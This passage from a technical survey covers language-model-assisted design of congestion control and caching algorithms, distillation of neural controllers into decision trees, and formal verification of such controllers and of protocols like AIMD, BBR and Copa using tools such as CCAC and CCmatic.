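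Rozen-Schiff and colleagues chose the best function from each run using the same kind of test that produced the published score, usually ten 30-second trials. Some of the gain is therefore probably luck, though gains this large are unlikely to be luck alone. Hercules was the only competitor. The main text prints none of the new functions, so readers can't judge how clear they are. The functions also lack the mathematical analysis that designers of such protocols normally do to show that competing senders settle into a stable state. The evidence on fairness comes from two experiments, in which pairs of connections with equal needs got equal shares.

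The choice of language model mattered greatly. At most about 2% of GPT-5's functions were invalid, while around 80% of a small open model's functions failed to compile.

### CCA Reimagined: writing down what a language model does

*CCA Reimagined* still uses a neural teacher, a language model not trained specifically for congestion control. In a simulator, GPT-4o-mini received recent congestion windows, round-trip times, throughputs and counts of retransmitted packets, and returned the next window. Calls to a language model are slow and cost money, so the sender made one about every 800 acknowledgements. Standard TCP handled start-up and timeouts.

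On a mobile bandwidth trace from New York with an average capacity of about 18 Mbps, this controller delivered 17.9 Mbps with a typical round-trip time of 74 milliseconds, compared with 17.6 Mbps and 71 milliseconds for BBR. When two senders using this controller shared the link with one BBR sender, the BBR sender took 66% of the bandwidth.

With their step sizes, the rules that GPT-5 drew from the log of this trace are:

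- After one or two retransmissions, cut the window by 25%. After three or more, cut it by 50%.
- If the round-trip time rises without retransmissions, cut the window by about 10%.
- Every 1.5 to 2 seconds, if there were no retransmissions, the round-trip time has moved by no more than 2 or 3 milliseconds and throughput isn't falling, add one to three packets.
- Otherwise, keep the window as it is.

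The researchers judged by eye how well these rules agreed with the controller. In one stretch of the log, for example, the window falls from 322 to 242 and then to 121 kilobytes, a cut of 25% followed by one of 50%. They reported neither a fidelity percentage nor a test in which the rules replaced the language model, and the log they checked the rules against was the same one GPT-5 had summarized. This evidence is much weaker than that for Metis's trees, which ran in place of their teachers. GPT-5 also suggested settings for satellite links, although its log came from a single mobile trace.

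The prompt already contained many of the rules, such as cutting the window after retransmissions or when delay rose without a gain in throughput. The log mainly adds the sizes of the steps, and even these may reflect the instructions. In an earlier version, the controller cut the window by exactly 50% every time. The researchers attribute this to textbooks in the model's training data, but their prompt for that version capped cuts at 50%, which may be a simpler explanation.

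### How direct search compares with distillation

A direct search avoids some of distillation's problems. Its result doesn't depend on how good a teacher is or how accurately the algorithm copies it. Each candidate also runs on its own in the evaluator, so its score reflects the situations its own mistakes lead to. DAgger needs several rounds of data collection to cover such situations.

Without a teacher, however, the search has much less information. A teacher supplies the right action for every observation, thousands of times per run, while an evaluator returns one score for a whole program. PolicySmith could therefore try only hundreds of candidates per search, and it needed a template that made most of them plausible.

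The search also depends on what the language model already knows. Dwivedula and colleagues point out that many good caching algorithms recombine older ones, which suits a model trained on existing code. They expect that entirely new structures may still need human insight. Examples in the prompt can make this dependence worse. One-shot prompting was the least successful strategy in GenCC, and in *CCA Reimagined* a single sample decision in the prompt raised the average round-trip time from 93 to 113 milliseconds because the model tended to copy its values.

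Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Glia* that searches driven by a score alone tend to produce weighted sums with arbitrary-looking weights, which explain little and can fail after small changes in the workload. PolicySmith's caching rule fits this description. The Glia system uses language models as agents that form a hypothesis, run experiments and study the measurements before they change the code.

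Hamadanian and colleagues tested Glia on a program that distributes requests to a language model over a group of graphics processors. A hundred programs that various models wrote from a prompt alone did worse than a human expert's. Glia's agents first tried simple variations without success, then measured where the time went. They found that the processors were running out of memory and restarting 26% of the requests. The resulting program completed requests 1.6 times as fast on average as OpenEvolve's. It also came with an explanation of its design, which neither distillation nor a score alone provides. The researchers report that Glia took two hours, compared with two weeks for the expert.

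*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) also reports that generated algorithms beat human designs on key performance problems in computer systems, but says the approach is at a very early stage. Results from 2026 are uneven. *IteRate* (2026) used AI to write kernel programs that choose Wi-Fi transmission rates, and ran them on 58 real devices. Web pages loaded 21% faster and peak throughput was 21% higher than with Minstrel, the widely used handwritten algorithm. Pages also loaded in 52% less time than with OpenEvolve's programs. *EvoSignal* (2026) applies evolutionary code search to traffic lights and, like PolicySmith, uses the language model only during design.

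*Polymorph* (November 2026) had less success with the Linux page cache, which keeps recently used file data in memory. OpenEvolve with Gemini 3.1 Pro did not significantly improve throughput over the existing policies, even on the short traces used for the search. A second framework, SkyDiscover, never produced a program that the kernel's verifier accepted.

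## What can be proved about a decision-tree controller?

Decision trees suit proofs because each leaf corresponds to a simple region of states. If every test compares one input with a threshold, the tests on the path to a leaf restrict each input to a range. The states within those ranges form a *box* (an interval for one input, a rectangle for two, and so on), and the tree outputs the same action everywhere in it.

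This makes single decisions easy to check. At a latency ratio of 1.15 and a sending ratio of 1.00, the toy tree from the first section raises the rate. The nearest box with a different action starts at a sending ratio of 1.05, and the next at a latency ratio of 1.25. A measurement error of up to 0.05 in both inputs therefore can't change the action. Bastani and colleagues ran this kind of check on their 769-node Pong tree, and it took just under three seconds for each of five states. On a neural network that played the same game, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. The advantage shrinks as trees grow, and the check took 36 to 40 seconds on the DAgger tree with 7,967 nodes.

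Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification. It needs no model of the environment, but a policy can pass it in every state and still cause an accident through small errors that build up over a long run. To rule that out, a proof has to cover how the controller and its environment interact over time.

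### Pushing a box of states forward

Take an invented example in which a queue holds between 20 and 60 packets. At each step, a tree with a single test adds 10 packets if the queue is below 40 and removes 15 otherwise. To find every queue length that can occur after one step, cut the range at the threshold and move each piece:

- 20 to 40 becomes 30 to 50;
- 40 to 60 becomes 25 to 45.

Together the pieces cover 25 to 50. At the next step, the part from 25 to 40 becomes 35 to 50, and the part from 40 to 50 becomes 25 to 35, so the result again lies between 25 and 50. The range maps into itself, so these few additions prove that the queue never leaves it, for every starting length and however long the controller runs.

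The example assumes that nothing else changes the queue. If other traffic can add or remove up to 2 packets per step, the ranges after the first step are 28 to 52 and 23 to 47. A queue in the combined range, 23 to 52, also stays in that range at every later step, so the proof still holds with slightly wider limits. The proof does not cover a step in which other traffic adds 20 packets.

Cutting a box at a threshold is always exact. Moving it is exact in the queue example, because adding a constant shifts the whole box, but it usually isn't when two quantities interact. Suppose a position and a speed both lie between 0 and 1, and the new position is their sum. A new position of 2 can occur only with a speed of 1, but the smallest box around the results also contains position 2 with speed 0, and it has twice the area of the true set. A verifier that works with boxes keeps the larger box so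 that it misses no state that can occur. If it finds no unsafe state in the box, it has proved the system safe for that step, but if it finds one, the alarm may be false because that state may be impossible to reach.

Some verifiers instead use *zonotopes*, which are symmetric shapes such as parallelograms. Zonotopes track linear motion exactly, but a threshold usually cuts them into pieces that aren't zonotopes, so the error arises when the verifier approximates those pieces.

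The number of boxes is a bigger problem. A tree with 100 leaves can cut each box into up to 100 pieces at every step, so one box can become a million after three steps. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues point out in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that trees are harder to verify than neural networks in this respect. A network usually gives similar actions in similar states, so neighbouring states tend to stay together, whereas a tree can send two neighbours in opposite directions. They also prove that no program can decide safety for every tree-controlled system over unlimited time, even if the surroundings follow the simplest possible rules. A program can always decide safety over a fixed number of steps, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponential time.

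A step-by-step proof can also miss what happens between steps. A drone that checks its position once per step might leave its safe corridor and return before the next check. Schilling and colleagues therefore follow the motion through the whole interval between decisions. They verified trees distilled from neural policies for several control tasks, including flying a four-rotor drone. In some cases, they could also show that the system would never reach states beyond those already computed.

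### The first proofs, from VIPER

In CartPole, a standard test task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top of it. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. In 2018 Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to distil a tree for a version in which the cart also has to move to the right. The tree had one test and two leaves, and achieved the maximum score of 200.

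The proof uses a logical formula instead of tracking boxes of possible states. The formula states that the four numbers describing the cart and pole all start within 0.05 of zero, that each later state follows from the previous one and the tree's action, and that the pole tilts too far at some point in the first ten steps. The SMT solver Z3 showed in 1.5 seconds that no values satisfy all three conditions, so the pole can't tilt too far in those ten steps if the cart moves as the formula assumes. The formula uses a linear approximation of the cart's motion that is good while the pole is nearly upright. In the usual version of the task, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the proof covers 0.2 seconds.

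Bastani and colleagues' proof for a toy version of Pong has no such time limit. A ball bounces around a box without friction, and the controller moves a paddle along the bottom to keep it in. They proved that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies from the new position, so the controller never loses.

The first attempt at this proof failed. The 31-node tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers saw that the tree chose a clearly poor action there and added one test at the top of the tree to replace it. Z3 verified the repaired tree in under five seconds. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem.

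They also proved that a CartPole tree is *stable*, so from any state close enough to upright, the system settles back to rest. Neither their first tree nor its neural teacher was stable. Both still scored perfectly, because the score only measures whether the pole stays up. They therefore distilled a new tree from a classical controller, with a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed push. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that is zero at rest and is positive and always decreasing everywhere else. It guarantees a return to rest from any state in which all four numbers are within 0.03 of zero, again for an approximation of the real motion.

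### VESPA: longer proofs through retraining

König and colleagues later returned to CartPole with larger trees and a verifier that propagates boxes of states. A run fails if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track, and the proof must cover 200 steps.

The researchers began with six trees that scored close to the maximum of 500, three from VIPER and three from SYMPOL, which trains trees without a teacher. All six passed the ten-step check from 2018, but none could be verified for 200 steps, and one could be verified for only 27. A proof that covers few steps may mean only that the verifier was too conservative or ran out of memory, so the researchers also searched for real failures. One of the VIPER trees failed before step 200 from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test with 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a state. The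 researchers extracted 21 VIPER trees in all and found real failures in 20 of them.

VESPA uses the verifier's findings to improve the tree:

1. Push the box of starting states forward until part of it becomes unsafe.
2. Trace that part back, by ten steps for CartPole, to states from which a better action might still have saved the run.
3. Train the tree further, and start half of the practice runs from those states.
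4. Verify the new tree, and on CartPole keep it only if the proof reaches at least as far as before.

The second task was the mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can reach the top of a hill. The proof must show that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position. For comparison, König and colleagues also ran the loop without step 2, so that all practice runs began from ordinary starting states.

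| | CartPole | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Proved before retraining | 63.8 steps on average | 55.7% of starting positions |
| Proved after VESPA | at least 92.7 steps | all starting positions in 53 of 60 runs |
| Proved after ordinary retraining | at least 85.2 steps | all starting positions in 46 of 60 runs |
| Return before retraining | 496 | 84 |
| Return after VESPA | 423 | 92 |
| Return after ordinary retraining | 477 | 92 |

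No CartPole tree got a full proof. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs, so the table gives only lower bounds. Retraining made the proofs longer but lowered the return from 496 to 423. A CartPole run earns one point per step until it fails, so the retrained trees dropped the pole, or left the track, sooner on average. König and colleagues suspect this happened because the practice runs stopped at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. An engineer who needs the controller to work for longer than the proof covers might well prefer the original tree.

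Ordinary retraining accounts for much of the improvement on both tasks. The verifier's counterexamples sped up the improvement. With them, VESPA's CartPole trees reached about 85 verified steps after two rounds, while ordinary retraining took ten.

The results are much better on the mountain car, and the proofs did not lower the return. This task is far smaller. The car always starts at rest, so the starting states differ only in position, and the researchers could cut them into 16,384 narrow slices and verify each one separately. CartPole's starting states vary in four dimensions, so the same number of pieces would divide each dimension into only about 11 parts. False alarms were also rare on the mountain car. When the researchers checked the original trees with coarser slices, 98.6% of the slices without a proof contained a real failure.

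### Five drones and 18 properties

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied a larger system. Five simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three targets together. Each drone's neural policy chooses one of five moves and one of 128 messages to send to the other drones.

A tree fitted to a drone's 14 raw inputs matched the network on only 78.2% of decisions. The researchers then designed 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target, the number of drones within range and the messages received. With these features, the tree matched the network on 97.9% of decisions. Most of the gain came from the features about positions and distances.

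Such features complicate the proof. A limit on the distance to a target describes a disc on the grid instead of a box, so cutting boxes at thresholds no longer works. Farooq and Iqbal could avoid this problem because their grid has a finite number of states. They translated every test into whole-number arithmetic (a distance of at most 3.5 cells becomes a squared distance of at most 12) and checked the result with PRISM, a model checker that computes the probability of an event from all the states a system can reach.

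Each tree has about 1,800 leaves, far too many for a person to read. For audits, the researchers suggest extracting only the branches that lead to leaves where collisions are likely, which gives pieces of 8 to 15 nodes.

The trees met 16 of the 18 required properties, including all five safety properties. The two they did not meet were capturing all three targets in time and dividing up roles. The table compares some of the computed results with simulated runs of the original networks.

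| Property | Required probability | Trees (computed) | Networks (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Crossing the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Always keeping the minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Capturing at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Capturing all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

These probabilities are less certain than the word "verification" suggests, because PRISM computes precise answers for a model that is partly a statistical estimate. All five drones together have too many possible states for PRISM, so it examines two at a time. The chance of any collision is at most the sum of the ten pairs' collision probabilities. That bound is sound, but the other three drones still affect each pair, and Farooq and Iqbal replaced them with random movements estimated from 1,000 recorded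 runs. They also made each leaf choose a random action some of the time, to imitate the tree's errors. They say they don't claim the model's results are conservative.

One of their safety margins is also wrong. For seven drones, which form 21 pairs, they calculate a worst-case error of 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 percentage points and say that this leaves the collision risk well below the 1% limit. An error of 1.68 points would exceed the limit by itself, so the calculation doesn't support the guarantee. The real error is probably much smaller, because 0.08 points was the change in the total risk when they halved the number of recorded runs, and they then applied it to every pair.

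### Why the proof doesn't cover the network

Farooq and Iqbal use the trees only to try to show that the original networks are safe. But the network departs from the tree on 2.1% of decisions, and it may then enter states that the tree never reaches and the proof doesn't cover.

The size of the gap can be bounded. Until the first disagreement, tree and network behave identically, so the outcome of a run can differ only if they disagree at least once. The chance of that is at most the number of steps times the chance of disagreement per step. For the drones this gives

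collision risk of the network ≤ 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2,

which is useless, because no probability exceeds 1. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this. To guarantee a risk below 1%, tree and network could disagree on no more than about one decision in 28,000. The test of fidelity used only 20,000 decisions, too few to establish such a rate even if every one had matched.

High agreement does not guarantee that a controller meets its requirement in practice either. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small neural policies and then computed how each policy behaved. In one task, a taxi must complete two trips without carrying a passenger with less than four units of fuel. One policy chose the best action in only 37.9% of states, yet it met the requirement with certainty because it never entered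 the states where it chose wrongly. After a round of corrections, it chose the best action in 98.4% of states but met the requirement with probability zero. These policies are networks, and Gross measured their agreement with the best actions instead of a teacher's, but the same can happen to a distilled tree.

A fault in the tree may not exist in the neural network it was trained to imitate. Bastani and colleagues tested the network on the starting position from which the tree had lost at toy Pong, and the network didn't lose. They couldn't tell whether it would lose from other starting positions.

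To compare the original networks with the trees, Farooq and Iqbal ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes. The safety results differed from those of the trees by at most 0.6 percentage points, while the results for capturing all three targets differed by 4.4 points. They attribute the smaller difference in safety to where the trees and networks disagreed. 68% of the disagreements happened when a drone had at least three others in range, and only 7% when it was close enough to another drone to collide.

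This is decent evidence that the networks rarely collide, but it comes from the sampling, which directly estimates their collision risk at 0.2%, with a margin of about 0.1 percentage points. The proof about the trees adds little to it. Sampling also can't detect very rare failures, which are a main reason for wanting a proof. Even if 10,000 runs show no failures, the true failure rate could still be 0.03%, which is 2,500 times the rate at which the CartPole tree failed in VESPA's search.

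There are two ways to close the gap completely. One is to run the tree in place of the network, as Fuhrer and colleagues did on network cards, so that the proof covers the program in use. The other is to make the tree an exact copy of the network. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts a network into a tree that chooses the same action for every input. Each of the network's hidden units outputs either zero or a weighted sum, so the tree tests which of the two applies. After these tests, the network's outputs are linear formulas, and further tests find the largest one. The conversion leaves out branches that no input can reach.

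The network can then stay in use while the verifier works on the tree. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on a mountain-car task and twice as fast on CartPole. However, the tree is hard to read because each test compares a weighted sum of all inputs with a threshold. The leaves are therefore no longer boxes, and a person learns little more from the tree than from the network's weights. Chang and colleagues tested the method only on small control tasks. The number of nodes in the tree grows as a power of the width of the network's widest layer, rather than exponentially as in earlier conversions.

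### What the proofs assume

Any proof about a controller's behaviour over time needs a model of its surroundings. The equations or rules are fully known for toy Pong, CartPole and the grid of drones. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the original Atari Pong, so they could check how sensitive their tree was to small errors but not whether it would ever lose. A sender on the internet shares its links with unpredictable traffic, so a proof has to allow for a range of behaviour, as the two-packet disturbance did in the queue example, and the wider that range, the weaker the guarantee.

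A proof also covers only the starting states it was given. The drones start at random positions spread evenly over the grid, and Farooq and Iqbal warn that the results may not hold if the drones start in a cluster.

Most of the proofs cover only a fixed number of steps, because errors in the boxes add up and the pieces multiply. Proofs that cover runs of any length rely on finding a set of states that the system never leaves. Schubert and Höller's *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* looks for such a set automatically in systems whose states are whole numbers within fixed limits. The method begins with the starting states and repeatedly adds every state that can follow in one step, until no new states appear. If none of the states found is unsafe, the policy is safe for runs of any length.

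Schubert and Höller's method handles policies that add up the outputs of several trees, like the one on NVIDIA's network cards. Such policies are much harder to cut into boxes because the number of leaf combinations grows so quickly. Ten trees with 16 leaves each have about a trillion combinations, although many are impossible. The method stores sets of states in compressed diagrams and computes the policy's action only for states the search has reached. On a standard set of test problems, it verified more policies in less time than the method in Jain, Cascioli and colleagues' *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024), which groups similar states together to keep the search small.

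The number of dimensions is the hardest limit to get around. Halving the width of every box takes 4 times as many boxes in two dimensions and 16 times as many in four, and would take about a billion times as many with Aurora's thirty inputs. For the drones, going from five to seven raised the number of states from 1.3 million to 9.9 million and the computing time from 52 minutes to almost four hours. A short tree doesn't remove this limit, because the verifier has to track everything that affects the next state, including quantities the tree never tests.

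## What can be proved about a congestion control algorithm?

It is easy to prove that the toy decision tree cuts the sending rate whenever the latency ratio exceeds 1.25, but the proof doesn't show how much of a link's capacity the tree would use. If a Wi-Fi router on the example link starts holding every packet for an extra 20 milliseconds, the tree keeps cutting the rate even though no packets are waiting at the bottleneck.

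A proof about utilisation, delay or loss needs a model of the path as well as the sender's rule. The checks that Zangooei and colleagues ran on Aurora have no path model, so they can't establish that Aurora keeps a link busy. A useful model has to include the odd behaviour of real paths, but not conditions so severe that no algorithm could perform well.

### CCAC's path model

CCAC, the tool that Arun and colleagues presented in 2021, treats the whole path as one queue followed by a fixed delay. Tokens arrive at the link's average capacity *C*, and each byte that leaves the queue uses up one token. The path may hold packets back even when it has tokens for them, but it must use every token it keeps within *D* seconds. It can discard new tokens only when it has more tokens than waiting bytes. It can drop packets only when the waiting bytes exceed the tokens by the size of the bottleneck's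 queue. If *S*(*t*) is the number of bytes delivered by time *t* and *W*(*t*) the number of tokens discarded, then

*C*(*t* − *D*) − *W*(*t* − *D*) ≤ *S*(*t*) ≤ *Ct* − *W*(*t*).

With *D* = 60 milliseconds on the example link, the path can deliver nothing for 60 milliseconds and then 150 packets at once. Wi-Fi devices that bundle acknowledgements, busy operating systems, and rate limiters that allow short bursts all behave like this. The model assigns no probabilities to these patterns because nobody knows how likely each one is on the internet, so a proof has to cover every permitted pattern, however unlikely.

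The researchers also proved that two consecutive stretches of path with unlimited queues fit the same model, with the lower of the two capacities and the sum of the two values of *D*. One queue can therefore represent a long chain of devices. They usually set *D* to one round trip, since a sender can't react faster than that. They kept the capacity fixed because no algorithm works on a path whose capacity can change arbitrarily at any moment.

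### How the solver looks for a bad run

The user writes the algorithm as constraints that hold at every time step. For AIMD they are roughly:

- if the sender detects a loss and hasn't cut its window within the last round trip, windowₜ = ½ × windowₜ₋₁;
- if a round trip passes without a loss, windowₜ = windowₜ₋₁ + one packet.

The user then adds the negation of the property to be proved. To prove that the link is at least half used over *T* steps, the user adds *S*(*T*) − *S*(0) < 0.5*CT*. The SMT solver Z3 searches for values of the variables that satisfy all the constraints. A solution is a counterexample, a complete run in which the link is less than half used. If no solution exists, the property holds on every path in the model. The code that Arun, Arashloo and colleagues published can also return "unknown" if Z3 runs out of time.

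CCAC divides each round trip into one to three steps to keep the search small. This discrete model allows every behavior the continuous model allows and a few more, so its proofs also hold for the continuous model, but a person has to check that a counterexample could really happen. The tool also measures data and time in units that make the capacity and the empty-path round trip constants, so a single proof covers links of every speed and length for a given ratio of *D* to the round trip.

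An algorithm that starts with a tiny window will underuse a link for a while, which isn't a flaw. To find only lasting underuse, Arun and colleagues required the run to end in the state it started in, so that the underuse could repeat forever. Queries about BBR with up to 20 steps took a few minutes on a laptop.

### A run that defeats AIMD

Give the example link a queue of 300 packets, twice its bandwidth-delay product. According to the textbook analysis, AIMD loses packets only when its window exceeds 450. CCAC produced the following run, with *D* equal to one empty-path round trip:

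1. The path delays every packet by an extra 60 milliseconds, so the window can grow to 600 packets before the queue overflows.
2. The path drops one packet. The sender halves its window to 300, but it still has more packets than that in flight, so it sends nothing until acknowledgements bring the number down to 300.
3. The path delivers nothing for 60 milliseconds. Then 150 acknowledgements arrive in a burst, and they reveal that the other 150 packets are lost.
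4. The sender had transmitted these packets before its last cut, so it treats the losses as part of the same event and doesn't cut again. It now has nothing in flight and a window of 300, so it sends 300 packets at once.
5. The burst overflows the queue. This time the lost packet left the sender after the last cut, so the sender halves its window again, to 150.

A window of 150 packets would normally fill the link, but the extra delay lengthens a round trip to 120 milliseconds, so the link runs at half its capacity and the sequence can repeat. One standard precaution is to limit how many packets a sender transmits per acknowledgement. It fails here because a burst of real acknowledgements arrives just as the sender learns of the losses. Spacing packets out at up to twice the average rate, as Linux once did, doesn't rule out premature losses either.

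### Problems in BBR and Copa

BBR looks for spare capacity by sending 25% faster for one round trip in every eight, then 25% slower for the next. When it is sending at 3 Mbps on the 30 Mbps example link, the faster round trip adds about four packets. If the path delays these slightly, into the slower round trip, acknowledgements keep arriving at exactly 3 Mbps and BBR's estimate of the capacity never rises. CCAC found runs like this for every utilisation level the researchers asked about, however low.

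The researchers proposed pacing packets at twice the estimated rate. With that change, CCAC found no steady run below full utilisation when the queue was unlimited, though they point out that this isn't a proof for runs of every length. Facebook had made the same change independently, and according to Arun, Meta uses it for most of its user-facing traffic.

Copa, a handwritten algorithm that responds to delay, estimates queueing from the lowest round-trip time it measured during the last round trip. It assumes that the queue on an underused link empties at least once in that time, which exposes the true delay. CCAC showed that this works if only one device on the path causes jitter, and proved that Copa then keeps the link at least 50% busy. With two such devices, one queue can be full while the other is empty, so the total delay may never drop and Copa's throughput can fall almost to zero.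 Two of Copa's designers also worked on CCAC, and they hadn't thought of this case.

The 50% result covers runs of any length, although each solver query covers only a few steps. The researchers guessed a set of states and had the solver prove that Copa moves towards this set from outside and never leaves it once inside. They had to understand the algorithm to find the right set. They did the same for AIMD, but repeated the proofs for a range of queue sizes instead of proving all sizes at once.

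These results apply to simplified versions of the algorithms, not to their code. The analyses of BBR and Copa also assume that the sender knows the round-trip time of the empty path. CCAC's 2021 version handled only one sender, because competing senders made the constraints too hard for Z3 to solve.

### The starvation theorem

With two senders, there is a limit to what anyone can prove. In 2022, Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, in *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control*, showed that a large class of algorithms can't guarantee both senders a reasonable share. The theorem covers any deterministic algorithm with two properties:

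- On a steady link without jitter, the round-trip time settles into a band whose width is at most δ. Both δ and the delay itself stay below fixed limits on all but very slow links.
- The algorithm uses at least some fraction *f* of every link, which may be as little as 1%.

If jitter can exceed 2δ, then for any ratio *s* there is a link, a starting state and a pattern of jitter that give one sender at least *s* times the other's throughput, however long both run. The researchers call this unbounded unfairness *starvation*.

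The proof relies on delays having an upper limit while link speeds have none. It uses a sequence of links, each at least *s*/*f* times as fast as the one before. The algorithm's delays on all these links fall within the same limited range, so two of the links, with capacities *C*₁ < *C*₂, must have almost the same delays. A sender alone on the slower link gets at most *C*₁, while one alone on the faster link gets at least *f* × *C*₂, which is at least *s* × *C*₁.

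If the two senders instead share a link of capacity *C*₁ + *C*₂, jitter on each path can make up the difference between the shared queue's delay and the delay each sender measured when it was alone. Each sender then gets the same measurements as before and, because the algorithm is deterministic, keeps sending at its old rate.

With Vegas, half a millisecond of jitter can be enough to keep two senders at very unequal rates, and Wi-Fi can add tens of milliseconds. Each Vegas sender tries to keep a few packets in the queue, for example four, which take 0.5 milliseconds to pass through a 96 Mbps link and 0.05 milliseconds to pass through a 960 Mbps link. If two senders share a 1,056 Mbps link with an empty queue, 0.5 milliseconds of jitter on one path and 0.05 milliseconds on the other are enough to hold them at 96 and 960 Mbps respectively.

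The theorem covers Vegas, FAST, Copa and PCC Vivace. BBR and Vivace choose some actions at random, so they don't strictly meet its conditions, but Arun and colleagues argue that this makes no practical difference. Their measurements on an emulated 120 Mbps link support them:

| Algorithm | Difference between the two senders | Throughputs (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| Copa | one packet of one sender returned 1 ms early | 8.8 and 95 |
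| BBR | round trips of 40 and 80 ms | 8.3 and 107 |
| PCC Vivace | one sender's acknowledgements arrived only every 60 ms | 9.9 and 99.4 |
| PCC Allegro | 2% random loss for one sender | 10.3 and 99.1 |

Allegro responds to loss instead of delay, so the theorem does not cover it, but a similar argument applies. Jitter does not starve AIMD or CUBIC if the queue is large enough, because they repeatedly fill and drain it, which makes their delays vary widely. In one simulation, delayed acknowledgements gave one sender only about three times the throughput of the other. Random loss on one path can still starve a sender using either algorithm.

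The theorem doesn't depend on how a rule is written or where it came from, so a tree or formula distilled from a neural network can starve a sender in the same way if the delays it produces settle into a narrow band.

Arun (2022), in *Congestion control algorithms are not fair*, noted that an algorithm might avoid unfairness by keeping delay bounded without letting it settle. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2026) presented such an algorithm in *FRCC*. In Vegas, each sender infers its fair rate from the queueing delay. That rate can be anything from kilobits to gigabits per second, so a small error in the delay becomes a large error in the rate. In FRCC, each sender infers only the number of senders from the delay. With 10 milliseconds of queueing per sender, an error of 1 millisecond shifts the count by 0.1. Each sender estimates the link's capacity separately, using bursts large enough to stand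 out from the jitter, and divides it by the count to get its share.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that with jitter, one of two FRCC senders gets at most 6.6 times the throughput of the other. The proof assumes equal round-trip times and bursts that never coincide, among other simplifications. A ratio of 6.6 is still very unequal, but no earlier algorithm that limits delay had any proved bound under this kind of jitter. *Contracts*, a related paper by Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, finds that the signal senders use to communicate their fair shares largely determines how robust an algorithm can be.

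### CCmatic: searching for a rule that has a proof

CCAC shows where an algorithm fails but not how to fix it. In 2024, Agarwal, Arun and colleagues, in *Towards provably performant congestion control*, added a search and called the result CCmatic. It works in a loop:

1. A generator, which is also an SMT solver, proposes a rule.
2. A verifier looks for a run on the path model in which the rule breaks the required property.
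3. If it finds one, the generator rules out every candidate that would choose the same sending rates in that run, and proposes another.
4. The loop ends when the verifier finds no bad run or the generator has no candidates left.

The rules use limits on what the path could be, given everything the sender has observed, rather than raw delays and losses. For example, a path with capacity *C* can deliver at most *C*(*T* + *D*) bytes in *T* seconds. If 100 packets arrive in 60 milliseconds and *D* is 60 milliseconds, the capacity must be at least 100 packets per 120 milliseconds, or 10 Mbps. The researchers call the full set of paths that fit the observations the sender's *beliefs*. They proved that if some deterministic algorithm can achieve a given property, so can one that uses only this set. CCmatic uses simple upper and lower limits instead of the full set, so a suitable rule may still exist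 when its search fails.

The template is a chain of if/else statements. Each condition and each rate is a weighted sum of these limits and a few constants, with weights from a short list, such as the multiples of 0.5 from −3 to 3. With two possible rates there are about 30,000 candidates, and with four there are about 300 billion.

The table shows the main algorithms CCmatic found. *L* and *U* are the lower and upper limits on the link's capacity, and *p* is one packet per round trip. The times are for complete searches, which usually found several solutions.

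| Algorithm | Sending rate | Queue sizes covered | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| cc_qdel | *L*/2 if packets are certainly queueing, otherwise 2*L* | unlimited | 48 seconds |
| cc_probe_fast | *L* if *U* < 2*L*, otherwise 2*L* | one small size | 1.4 hours |
| cc_probe_drain | 2*L* + *p* if *U* > 2*L* − 2*p*, otherwise *L* − *p* | any | 2.1 hours |
| cc_probe_slow | *L* minus a term for the queue if more than one packet may be waiting, otherwise 2*L* + *p* | any | 5.4 hours |
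| cc_probe_qdel | *p*, *L* or 2*L* + *p*, depending on the gap between *L* and *U* and on the queueing delay | any | 12.9 hours |

On the example link, a round trip takes 60 milliseconds when the path is empty, and jitter adds at most another 60, so a round trip above 120 milliseconds proves that packets are queueing and the link is busy. Under the first rule, the sender slows down only above that threshold. The toy tree at the start of this section cuts its rate at 75 milliseconds, when jitter alone could explain the delay.

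After the search, the researchers proved more exact guarantees, with *D* equal to the empty-path round trip. Once cc_qdel settles, it keeps the link at least 89% busy, provided the queue can hold six bandwidth-delay products. The round-trip time stays below 528 milliseconds on the example link, and cc_qdel loses at most three packets per empty-path round trip. For cc_probe_slow, the rule quoted from Agarwal in the first section, the proof guarantees 30% utilisation, well below the 80% target mentioned there. The round-trip time stays below 180 milliseconds, and cc_probe_slow loses at most two packets per empty-path round trip unless the capacity has just dropped. This proof also uses an easier path model, in which the path can delay packets but can't hide a growing queue by letting bursts through.

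A guarantee of 30% is high for CCAC's paths, on which Agarwal and colleagues say existing algorithms struggle to guarantee even 1%. They also tested both rules on emulated links with random jitter, which is much milder than the model's adversary, and both performed better than their guarantees.

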